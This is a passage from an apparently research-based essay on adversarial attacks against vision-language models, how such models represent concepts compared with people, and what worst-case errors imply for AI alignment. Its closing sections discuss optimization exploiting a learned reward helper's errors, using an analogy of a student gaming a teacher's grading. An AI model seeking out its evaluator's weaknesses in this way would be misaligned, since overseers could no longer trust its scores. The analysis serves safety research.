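On four of the five tasks, the complete model gained almost nothing from the picture or did worse with it. Fu and colleagues had to train an extra network to read depth from the encoder, so the depth comparison is less direct than the others. The readouts generally still worked on vectors deep inside the language model, so the information was still there. On most tasks, retraining the language model helped more than retraining the encoder or the projector, and the researchers conclude that the language model is the bottleneck.

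Newer models make better use of their encoders, at least for things that have names. Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, split about 23,000 matching questions by whether the marked point had a common name, like a bicycle's pedal, or none, like the joint between two frame tubes. For named points, the best answers from Qwen3-VL-8B were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 68.6% for a readout from its internal vectors. For unnamed points, the best answers were right 47.9% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the readout.

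The gap was wider for computer-generated squiggles. A readout matched them correctly 86.1% of the time, but Qwen3-VL-8B was correct 57.1% of the time when it answered directly and 37.7% when it reasoned step by step. Without a name to use, the model tended to produce descriptions that led to wrong matches. Teaching models arbitrary names for the squiggles improved their accuracy, and training them on the matching task itself improved it more. Shahgir and colleagues infer that the models normally turn what they can into words and compare the words instead of comparing the pictures directly.

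But a successful readout doesn't prove that a model uses the information. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) cites evidence that such tests can overstate how far a model's answers depend on the picture, unless researchers also test the model without the picture. Changing how a model treats the information gives more convincing evidence. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, used the attention in a model's deeper layers to find the relevant regions of a picture, then masked the input to highlight them. This raised accuracy in four model families without retraining.

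The language model can also make up for a weak encoding. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied three models built on CLIP. When they limited how much each visual vector could draw on the surrounding parts of the picture, the language model largely recovered the lost performance. So neither a good answer nor a bad one reliably shows what the encoding contains. Attacks on commercial models usually involve dogs, harbors and other things with familiar names, for which Shahgir and colleagues found that answers matched encodings most closely. For such images, the main subject of a description probably reflects the encoding.

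### One scene from conflicting signals

An attack sometimes replaces the source picture only partly, leaving the model to describe an image whose vectors represent two scenes. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar found that Qwen3-VL often describes one coherent scene with elements of both pictures, which they call semantic fusion, and usually does not report a conflict. After TokRA altered a photograph of a dog toward a picture of a cat, the model described the target's tabby cat lying on the source's sunlit stone steps, which still counted as a complete success by their strict criterion.

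Fusion also occurred in videos. In one case, the researchers altered a video of a cat toward a target video of someone preparing a sauce. The model described a person pouring a creamy liquid into a bowl, but it also mentioned a red-capped bottle and patterned tiles from the cat video. It identified the bottle's contents as olive oil and presented this as a hint about the recipe. In another case, the researchers altered a movie scene toward a video of someone peeling a potato. The model described the woman, outdoor setting and watermark from the movie, but said the woman was peeling a cylindrical object with a knife. When asked separately for the main object or activity, it answered "banana", which appears in neither video.

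Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar attribute fusion to the language model, which they say combines contradictory visual signals into a single coherent description. The olive oil fits this well, but the cat on the steps has a simpler explanation. TokRA matches the vectors position by position, so it may have succeeded where the dog was and fallen short where the steps were. The vectors would then already represent a cat on stone steps, and the language model would be describing them accurately. Either explanation could account for the banana. The language model may have inferred something people often peel, or the altered vectors may have ended up close to those for a banana. Reading out the content of each position separately, before the language model processes it, would help tell these explanations apart.

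Another of their results suggests that the language model does not invent a replacement scene by itself when the source object is weakened in the encoding. They adapted an existing method, PA-Attack, to push the encoder's vectors toward the target at an earlier point. As the perturbation budget rose from 4/255 to 16/255, the share of images for which Qwen3-VL denied that the source object was present rose from 7.5% to 31%. Yet it named the target as the main object in fewer than 1% of cases at either budget.

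### Similarity judgments with and without language

*Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (Du, Fu and colleagues, 2024) compares how people and models group 1,854 everyday objects. In each trial, a person or model is given three objects and picks the odd one out. Two objects count as similar if people or models tend to keep them together, whatever the third one is. The researchers collected 4.7 million choices from ChatGPT-3.5, which received descriptions in words, and another 4.7 million from Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received photographs. They compared these with 4.7 million choices that other researchers had collected from people.

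Du and colleagues used each set of choices to derive 66 dimensions, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", and gave every object a non-negative score on each one. Objects that score highly on the same dimensions count as similar. People and both models shared many dimensions, including those for animals, food and vehicles. Only the human choices yielded dimensions for white, red, black and tubular things. The models' choices yielded narrower categories that the human choices did not, such as headwear and frozen treats. A simple classifier sorted objects into 18 categories with 87.1% accuracy using the human dimensions, 83.4% using ChatGPT's and 78.3% using Gemini's.

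ChatGPT-3.5 thus did slightly better than Gemini without seeing any pictures. Humanlike groupings can evidently come from text alone, so finding them in a multimodal model's choices doesn't show that its visual encoding is humanlike. Du and colleagues provide a more direct check with Qwen2-VL, an open model, using 48 of the objects. The similarities implied by its choices correlated with the human ones at 0.70, but those calculated from its internal features correlated at only 0.42. For the text-only model Llama 3.1, the two figures were nearly equal, at 0.51 and 0.49. Qwen2-VL's answers were therefore more humanlike than its features appeared to be, though cosine similarity may be a crude way to read a model's features, which could account for part of the gap.

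Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, ran the same task on VGG-16, an image classifier with no language model. For each of 20 million triplets, they calculated which two pictures had the most similar vectors and counted the third as the odd one out. The network's similarities correlated at 0.55 with people's, and the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80. But most of the human dimensions concerned what things are, while the network's more often concerned how things look, or mixed the two.

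Dimensions that seemed to match could also differ. The network's animal dimension gave low scores to some pictures of animals and high scores to cages and mesh, perhaps because photographs of animals often include them. The researchers removed one dimension at a time to see which mattered most for each choice, and found that people and the network often picked the same odd one out for different reasons. CLIP leaned less toward appearance than VGG-16 did, but still more than people did.

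These differences are real, but not all of them are alien in the sense that matters for the dispute. People can see mesh, but they treat it as weaker evidence of an animal than the models do.

In a later study, *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) looked for groupings that nobody can make sense of. They derived 50 dimensions from each of 162 vision models and measured how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. Human raters then looked at the 64 highest-scoring pictures for each of 1,059 dimensions and judged what the pictures had in common. The raters found no clear pattern in 78% of the dimensions that recurred least, compared with 4% of those that recurred most. Of the dimensions that recurred most, 80% grouped pictures at least partly by meaning. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions also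 predicted human similarity judgments better.

This supports the idea that encoders share structure with people as well as with one another. If a perturbation transfers because it pushes the image along widely shared dimensions, people will be able to interpret most of those dimensions. However, the less widely shared dimensions contributed just as much to each model's pattern of similarities. An encoder can therefore have many humanlike groupings and also rely heavily on others that people find meaningless.

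The method would also miss the kind of weakness Tanay and Griffin describe. A feature that barely varies across ordinary photographs has little effect on how similar they are, so it would not show up as a dimension, but an attacker could still change it a great deal. We can therefore learn much more from the results of Mahner, Lam and colleagues about how encoders organize ordinary pictures than about what a perturbation exploits.

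### Ordinary concepts applied to a wrongly encoded scene

A vision-language model encodes a scene and reasons about it in separate steps, and an attack may damage only the encoding. If a perturbation makes the vectors for an image of a dog on a lawn resemble those for a harbor, a model that describes boats and water is using the concept of a harbor correctly. Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich describe their attacks this way, writing that the model responds honestly "to what it (incorrectly) perceives".

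They also consider an attacker with complete control over what the model perceives. Even this attacker should be unable to elicit some answers, because no picture would make them reasonable. In one test, the source image was a headline about the death of a billionaire and the target was a photograph of Elon Musk. Asked about the news itself, Grok rejected the claim that someone famous had died, because nothing else corroborated it. Asked only who the person was, it said Elon Musk. The perturbation had changed whom the model recognized, but the model could still judge whether a claim was believable.

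On this account, the model links pixels to the wrong concepts, but its knowledge of harbors or of Elon Musk is intact. This fits the evidence from redirected models well. It also removes one argument for the alien-features reading, since a model can describe an image wrongly without having a strange idea of what a harbor is.

But the link from pixels to concepts is also where the alien features would be. Even without an attacker, CLIP gives nearly identical embeddings to pictures that people easily tell apart, and VGG-16 treats mesh as evidence of an animal, so these encoders already sort pictures differently from people. If the model reasons correctly about a wrongly encoded scene, the error is in the encoder, but the cause could be either alien features or interference combined with an unconstrained search.

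The differences on ordinary pictures do not explain the adversarial errors either. An encoder that associates mesh with animals should make mistakes about empty cages, but that association does not predict that a change of 8/255 will make a model mistake a dog for a harbor. When Croce and colleagues brought an ordinary encoder closer to people by training it on human similarity judgments, it remained almost completely fragile.

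Most of these comparisons also use only the last layers of an encoder, but some language models receive vectors from earlier layers too. Qwen3-VL receives one set from the end of its encoder and three from earlier layers. Zhang, Narayan and Sarkar's attack at 4/255 met their strict criterion in 12.6% of cases when it matched only the final set to the target, and in 50.1% when it matched only the three earlier sets. The description apparently depends heavily on what the earlier layers encode, and those layers could group pictures differently than the encoder's output does.

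## What a worst-case error shows about a concept

If a small change to a photograph of a dog can make a model report a harbor, one might conclude that the model never had the concept of a dog. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Anyone who has the concept "dog" gives the same verdict on whether a picture shows a dog after a change that is irrelevant to dogs.
2. Vision-language models change their verdict after such changes.
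3. So vision-language models lack the concept "dog".

The logic is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

### People change their verdicts too

Premise 1, taken strictly, is false of people. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two equal lines look unequal because the arrowheads on one point outward and those on the other point inward. The arrowheads are irrelevant to length, yet they change what people say about it, and nobody concludes that people lack the concept of length. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives similar examples from language. Native speakers of English occasionally say "I swimmed yesterday", and they lose track of sentences with several nested clauses. They know the grammar, but their attention or memory fails.

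In *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence that overlooks such failures. The strict premise is an example, since it requires a consistency that people don't have.

A weaker, more plausible premise is that someone who has a concept gives the right verdict in good conditions, with time to look and a way to check. A person who measures two equal lines in a visual illusion will judge them equal, even though they still look unequal. Vision-language models do badly by this standard. More reasoning rarely prevents their errors, and being able to zoom in on the picture did not prevent o3's.

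Illusions are also a poor match for adversarial images because they mostly distort properties such as length, brightness or color. No known illusion lets an experimenter pick almost any wrong scene and make people report seeing it in a photograph of a dog.

Nobody can run a gradient search on a person. People discovered illusions by accident or by trial and error, while an attacker can calculate how every pixel value affects a network's output. Some researchers expect that an equally powerful search would find similar perturbations for people, while others think human vision works too differently for any to exist. The experiments on monkeys and with adversarially trained networks suggest that more accurate models of the brain yield stronger perturbations. The known effects on people are therefore a lower bound on the maximum, and nobody knows how far below it they are.

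### Fair comparisons

Firestone distinguishes competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Infants, for example, expect objects to fall. When psychologists show them a floating object, they stare at it longer than at one resting on a surface. Their poor motor control hides this knowledge. They drop their toys and seem surprised by peekaboo, so they can appear to know nothing about how objects behave.

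Removing a constraint can also provide evidence of a difference in competence. Chimpanzees raised near people don't learn to speak, perhaps only because they have the wrong vocal tract. Researchers removed that constraint by teaching sign language to a chimpanzee named Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it more plausible that chimpanzees lack the competence for language.

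Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving people machine limits, or giving each a version of the task that suits it. Elsayed and colleagues did the first by passing images through a model of the retina before their networks processed them, and Zhou and Firestone did the second by having people choose from a classifier's labels. In both studies, people's answers matched the machines' more closely than earlier comparisons had suggested, although Dujmović and colleagues later showed that the agreement on labels was often modest.

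Research on small patches of photographs supports suiting the task to people and networks separately. When researchers selected patches by testing people, people could recognize the object down to a critical size and then suddenly failed, while networks' accuracy declined gradually. When another group selected patches by testing networks, the networks' accuracy dropped just as sharply. The apparent basic difference in how people and networks recognize things may therefore have come from how the patches were selected.

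Comparisons using adversarial images have the same flaw in reverse, because attackers select the images by testing networks and then show them to people. A fair comparison would also include images found by an equally strong search for human errors.

The other constraints, the limits of human eyesight and a fixed list of labels, explain little about attacks on current vision-language models. A perturbation of 16/255 shows up on an ordinary screen, people can look at the picture for as long as they like, and the model can answer in its own words. Under these conditions, the model can still report a harbor where people report a dog.

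People may also understand more than they can report. In *Can you hear me now?*, Lepori and Firestone (2020) studied recordings that a speech recognizer accepted as commands but that sounded like noise to people. In an earlier study, nobody could transcribe such recordings. Lepori and Firestone set easier tasks than transcription in five experiments with 100 people each. In one, people heard familiar phrases played forward and backward and picked the version that contained English. In others, they completed a phrase such as "It is no use crying over spilled ..." or solved a simple sum. People showed some understanding in all five experiments.

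The researchers had made these recordings by removing many features from computer-generated speech, so traces of the words remained. A picture of a dog altered to make a model label it a harbor may contain no comparable traces of a harbor. The result still supports using forced-choice tests, which have also shown that people are slightly biased toward the target label when they view perturbed photographs.

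Competence is harder to separate from performance in a neural network than in a person. A person's working memory is distinct from their knowledge of grammar, but a network's weights determine both what it has learned and how it responds. The closest parallel to a memory limit may be superposition. A network could have an ordinary harbor feature and misread it because 200 other features overlap with it. Adversarial errors would then be failures of performance on the artifact reading and differences in competence on the alien-features reading.

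Researchers could test the performance explanation by relieving the constraint, as in the infant studies, and seeing whether the errors disappear. The available evidence points against this explanation. Widening the last layer of Stevinson and colleagues' image classifier barely helped it resist attacks, though this test left the earlier layers unchanged.

### Features that may be real

Premise 2 assumes that the perturbation is irrelevant to dogs. This is true in one sense, because changing pixels cannot change which animal was photographed. But the model's only evidence is the pixels. Ilyas and colleagues' relabeling experiment showed that perturbations can contain patterns that are more common in real photographs of the target class. Such a perturbation is relevant evidence, even if people cannot perceive it.

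Buckner (2020) argues that these patterns may be processing artifacts rather than noise or real features of the things in the picture. Processing artifacts are systematic patterns that arise when an instrument interacts with the world. Buckner's view differs from the artifact reading because his artifacts can carry useful information. For example, a train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, although the horn itself doesn't change. The drop can mislead a naive listener, but someone who understands it can use it to estimate the train's speed.

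Another of Buckner's examples is closer to what a network does. Suppose someone adds up smooth waves to approximate a signal that jumps between two values. Near each jump, the sum overshoots by about 9% of the jump's height. Adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump but never removes it. The overshoot is good evidence of where the jump is, but it is misleading about the signal's height. Someone could use it to help time a heartbeat, but using it to set a pacemaker's voltage could cause a serious mistake.

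A non-robust feature could work the same way, helping a model sort ordinary photographs but misleading it when an attacker changes the feature directly. Or it could be a real pattern that people lack the senses to detect. Many animals, and some people, have four kinds of color-detecting cells instead of the usual three, and can see real differences in a bird's plumage that most people cannot.

Relying on an extra feature does not by itself make a concept alien. A birdwatcher with a fourth kind of cone cell might identify a species partly by a color nobody else sees and still share the concept of that species with other birdwatchers. But if someone changed only that color, she would probably report a familiar bird with odd feathers, not a lighthouse. The model's behavior is strange because a faint pattern overrides the ears, legs and lawn, which are all still visible.

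To tell artifacts from real patterns, Buckner recommends cataloging non-robust features and finding out which network designs and training choices produce them. He also recommends triangulation, because a feature that very different methods find independently is less likely to be an artifact. Perturbations transfer between companies' models, but the models' encoders may be too closely related for this to count as independent agreement. Li, Wang and colleagues found that perturbations transfer poorly between networks trained in different ways, which suggests that at least some of the features are artifacts of training.

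*The strangest error*, a reply to Buckner, argues that a theory of artifacts may be impossible, because separating real patterns from artifacts would require solving a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. In the puzzle, something is "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald seen so far fits "grue" as well as "green", so we cannot decide from past observations alone which word to use in predictions.

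That objection seems too strong. Early image generators left checkerboard patterns in their pictures. Researchers traced these patterns to a design choice, learned to predict them and reduced them without solving Goodman's puzzle. A limited theory of which training choices produce which fragile features could be just as useful. The objection is more convincing as a prediction that new errors will appear as developers remove the old ones, since a limited theory would not prevent that.

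### Strange errors and trust

Rathkopf and Heinrichs (2023), in *Learning to Live with Strange Error*, ask when people are justified in believing a model's output. They call an error strange if it results from a change that people either don't notice or consider irrelevant, and if people who knew the truth would find the answer radically wrong.

Rathkopf and Heinrichs borrow an example from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. Roger identifies pictures of cubes almost perfectly, but occasionally he calls a cube a hippopotamus. Humphreys suggests that such errors, however rare, would undermine our confidence in Roger's beliefs about cubes. They apply the same reasoning to medicine. Suppose an oncologist is right in 950 out of 1,000 cases and an AI system in 990. If they disagree about a patient, the error counts are a reason to believe the system. But we know roughly what kinds of mistakes doctors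 make, and the system's ten mistakes might be of a kind that no doctor would make. We therefore can't judge how far to believe the system from the number of its errors alone.

The evidence supports this conclusion better than the stronger claim that the model lacks a concept. A model could have the concept of a dog and still give unreliable answers when someone may have tampered with the picture.

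Rathkopf and Heinrichs explain strange errors by differences in which concepts people and machines treat as similar. A network might place an elephant closer to a cube than to a hippopotamus, which people would consider more similar. This could explain errors on unaltered photographs, but it fits targeted attacks less well. O-Attack succeeded more than three-quarters of the time with targets drawn at random, so a model need not place a harbor near a dog for an attack to make it confuse the two. Similarity still matters somewhat, since Zhang and colleagues at ETH Zurich found it easier to make models confuse some pairs of people than others.

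Rathkopf and Heinrichs also consider a rule that would limit strangeness. People would use a model only if no input could make its answer further from the truth than a set distance, measured by human judgments of similarity. They argue that testing can never show that a model meets this standard, because any test covers a limited sample of inputs. They add that the rule might exclude a strange but accurate model in favor of a less accurate one, when a patient may have more to gain from accuracy.

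### Agreement on average and in the worst case

The argument about concepts also runs together two kinds of agreement. Let m(x) be the model's answer to picture x and h(x) the answer people would give. For pictures drawn at random from ordinary ones, the average-case disagreement is

A = P( m(x) ≠ h(x) ),

where P is the probability. The worst-case disagreement is

W = P( m(x + δ) ≠ h(x + δ) for some allowed δ ).

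Here δ is again a perturbation within the budget. A counts the errors a user would meet by chance, and W counts the pictures for which a perfect search would find a δ that results in an error. W is never smaller than A, because δ can be zero, but it can be far larger.

A toy experiment by Gilmer and colleagues shows how large the gap between average and worst-case error can be. They trained a network to tell apart points on two spheres, one inside the other, in a high-dimensional space. The network made no errors on 10 million random points, yet its boundary between the spheres was in the wrong place in most directions. A search could therefore find points on one sphere that the network assigned to the other.

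In the 2024 post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*, Zack M. Davis describes the good performance of deep learning as a façade that adversarial examples expose. He traces both the performance and the adversarial examples to the fact that people can calculate how small changes affect a network's output. Developers use this calculation to train the network, and attackers can use it to fool the network.

The word "façade" is too strong, though. A low A is a real achievement, and people usually judge one another's concepts by the same measure. A parent who wants to know whether a child understands "dog" will point to a few animals and ask, without searching for a rare picture that would confuse the child. W has little bearing on whether a system has a concept if that means sorting ordinary things correctly. It matters more if having a concept means relying on the same features as people, because it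 shows where two systems diverge when the usual features no longer occur together.

W is also much harder to measure. A weak search misses errors and makes a model look safe, while a faulty one can make it look worse than it is. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) tested a defense for image classifiers called "Ensemble everything everywhere" and later corrected their results because a bug had made their perturbations ten times larger than the defense's limit.

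### A learned concept as a target

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as people intend. Developers cannot write down everything people want, so they often train a helper model on human judgments and then optimize the main system to get high scores from it. Worst-case agreement between the helper and people matters because the helper may score ordinary outputs correctly but some unusual ones too highly, and optimization can then lead the main system to produce those unusual outputs.

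Even simply picking the highest-scoring option tends to favor options whose scores are too high, an effect known as the optimizer's curse. Suppose many plans are equally good, and the helper scores each with an independent random error that follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the winning plan's score will be too high by about 1.5 if there are 10 plans, 3.2 if there are 1,000, and 4.9 if there are a million. A gradient search can exploit errors far more efficiently than this, just as an optimized perturbation affects a network far more than random noise does.

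*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that this is a serious problem for existing alignment proposals. The risk depends partly on how much computing power the main system has and how much information it has about the helper. It might have only a rough description of how the helper works, be able to query it, or have its weights. Secrecy offers limited protection, since researchers have often fooled models without having their weights. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* also points out that the "adversary" need not be intelligent, since ordinary training could find the helper's errors without anyone intending it to.

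Croce and colleagues' work on visual similarity is a close parallel. After training on human judgments, their ordinary CLIP encoder predicted those judgments very well, except when someone searched for its errors. Training the encoder adversarially first removed most of this weakness, so learning from human judgments does not make it inevitable.

Salvatore and colleagues call adversarial examples a "warmup problem" for alignment. In both cases, people want a system to behave well across an exponentially large space of inputs but can check only a tiny part of it. Salvatore and colleagues suggest that alignment may be even harder than the vision problem, which has been open for more than a decade, and hope that a solution for vision might carry over. Their argument is by analogy, because their measurements concern the images that networks accept as cats or bedrooms, and no experiment on such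 images can show how a model represents human values.

Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher, gave alignment researchers a similar warning in his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*. He said that if their field followed the same path as his, it might be in the same position in ten years.

### Replies from those who expect fewer problems

Some people expect alignment to be easier because they believe in natural abstractions, the idea that very different learners tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts summarize the world well. A model's concept of what people want would then be roughly right in the situations that normally arise. People don't search for exceptions in ordinary use. For example, someone who asks a chatbot about a holiday photograph is not optimizing the photograph's pixels to cause an error.

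The reply works well for that person. It is weaker for a public chatbot, which some users will deliberately attack, and for a system that uses a learned score to compare a huge number of plans or to train for a long time. The evidence from vision also shows that a model can share people's concepts and still make worst-case errors. Fort and Whitaker's images suggest that ordinary CLIP has learned what volcanoes look like to people, yet it still gives high scores to noise.

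Others accept that a strong search will defeat any learned score, and conclude that developers shouldn't build systems whose main goal is a high score. A student who wants to understand history and a student who wants only the highest grade from a particular teacher may both study hard at first. In time, the student who wants the grade may discover that the teacher overrates long essays and flattering references, and start producing those. The student who wants to understand history has no reason to look for such weaknesses. On this view, a system that cares about the outcome itself would consider ordinary plans rather than search for the one that best fools its evaluator.

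This would remove much of the pressure on the learned concept, but developers would probably still use some kind of score to train such a system. Training could therefore reward errors in the score before the system has the intended goal. The pressure would be weaker than in a search over every possible plan, though perhaps still strong enough to matter.

A more practical reply is that developers can keep retraining the helper on regular human judgments of the main system's latest outputs. An exploit would then last only until people noticed it, so a fragile helper would require more human judgments but need not cause a lasting failure.

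Adversarial training of image models works in a similar way, and it has made them much more robust without fully solving the problem. It has an advantage over alignment because a program can reuse the label "dog" for a slightly altered photograph of a dog, and so correct the network millions of times without human input. For an unfamiliar plan, people would have to work out the right answer themselves, which is slow, and a system that searches hard for their approval might find errors in their judgment too.
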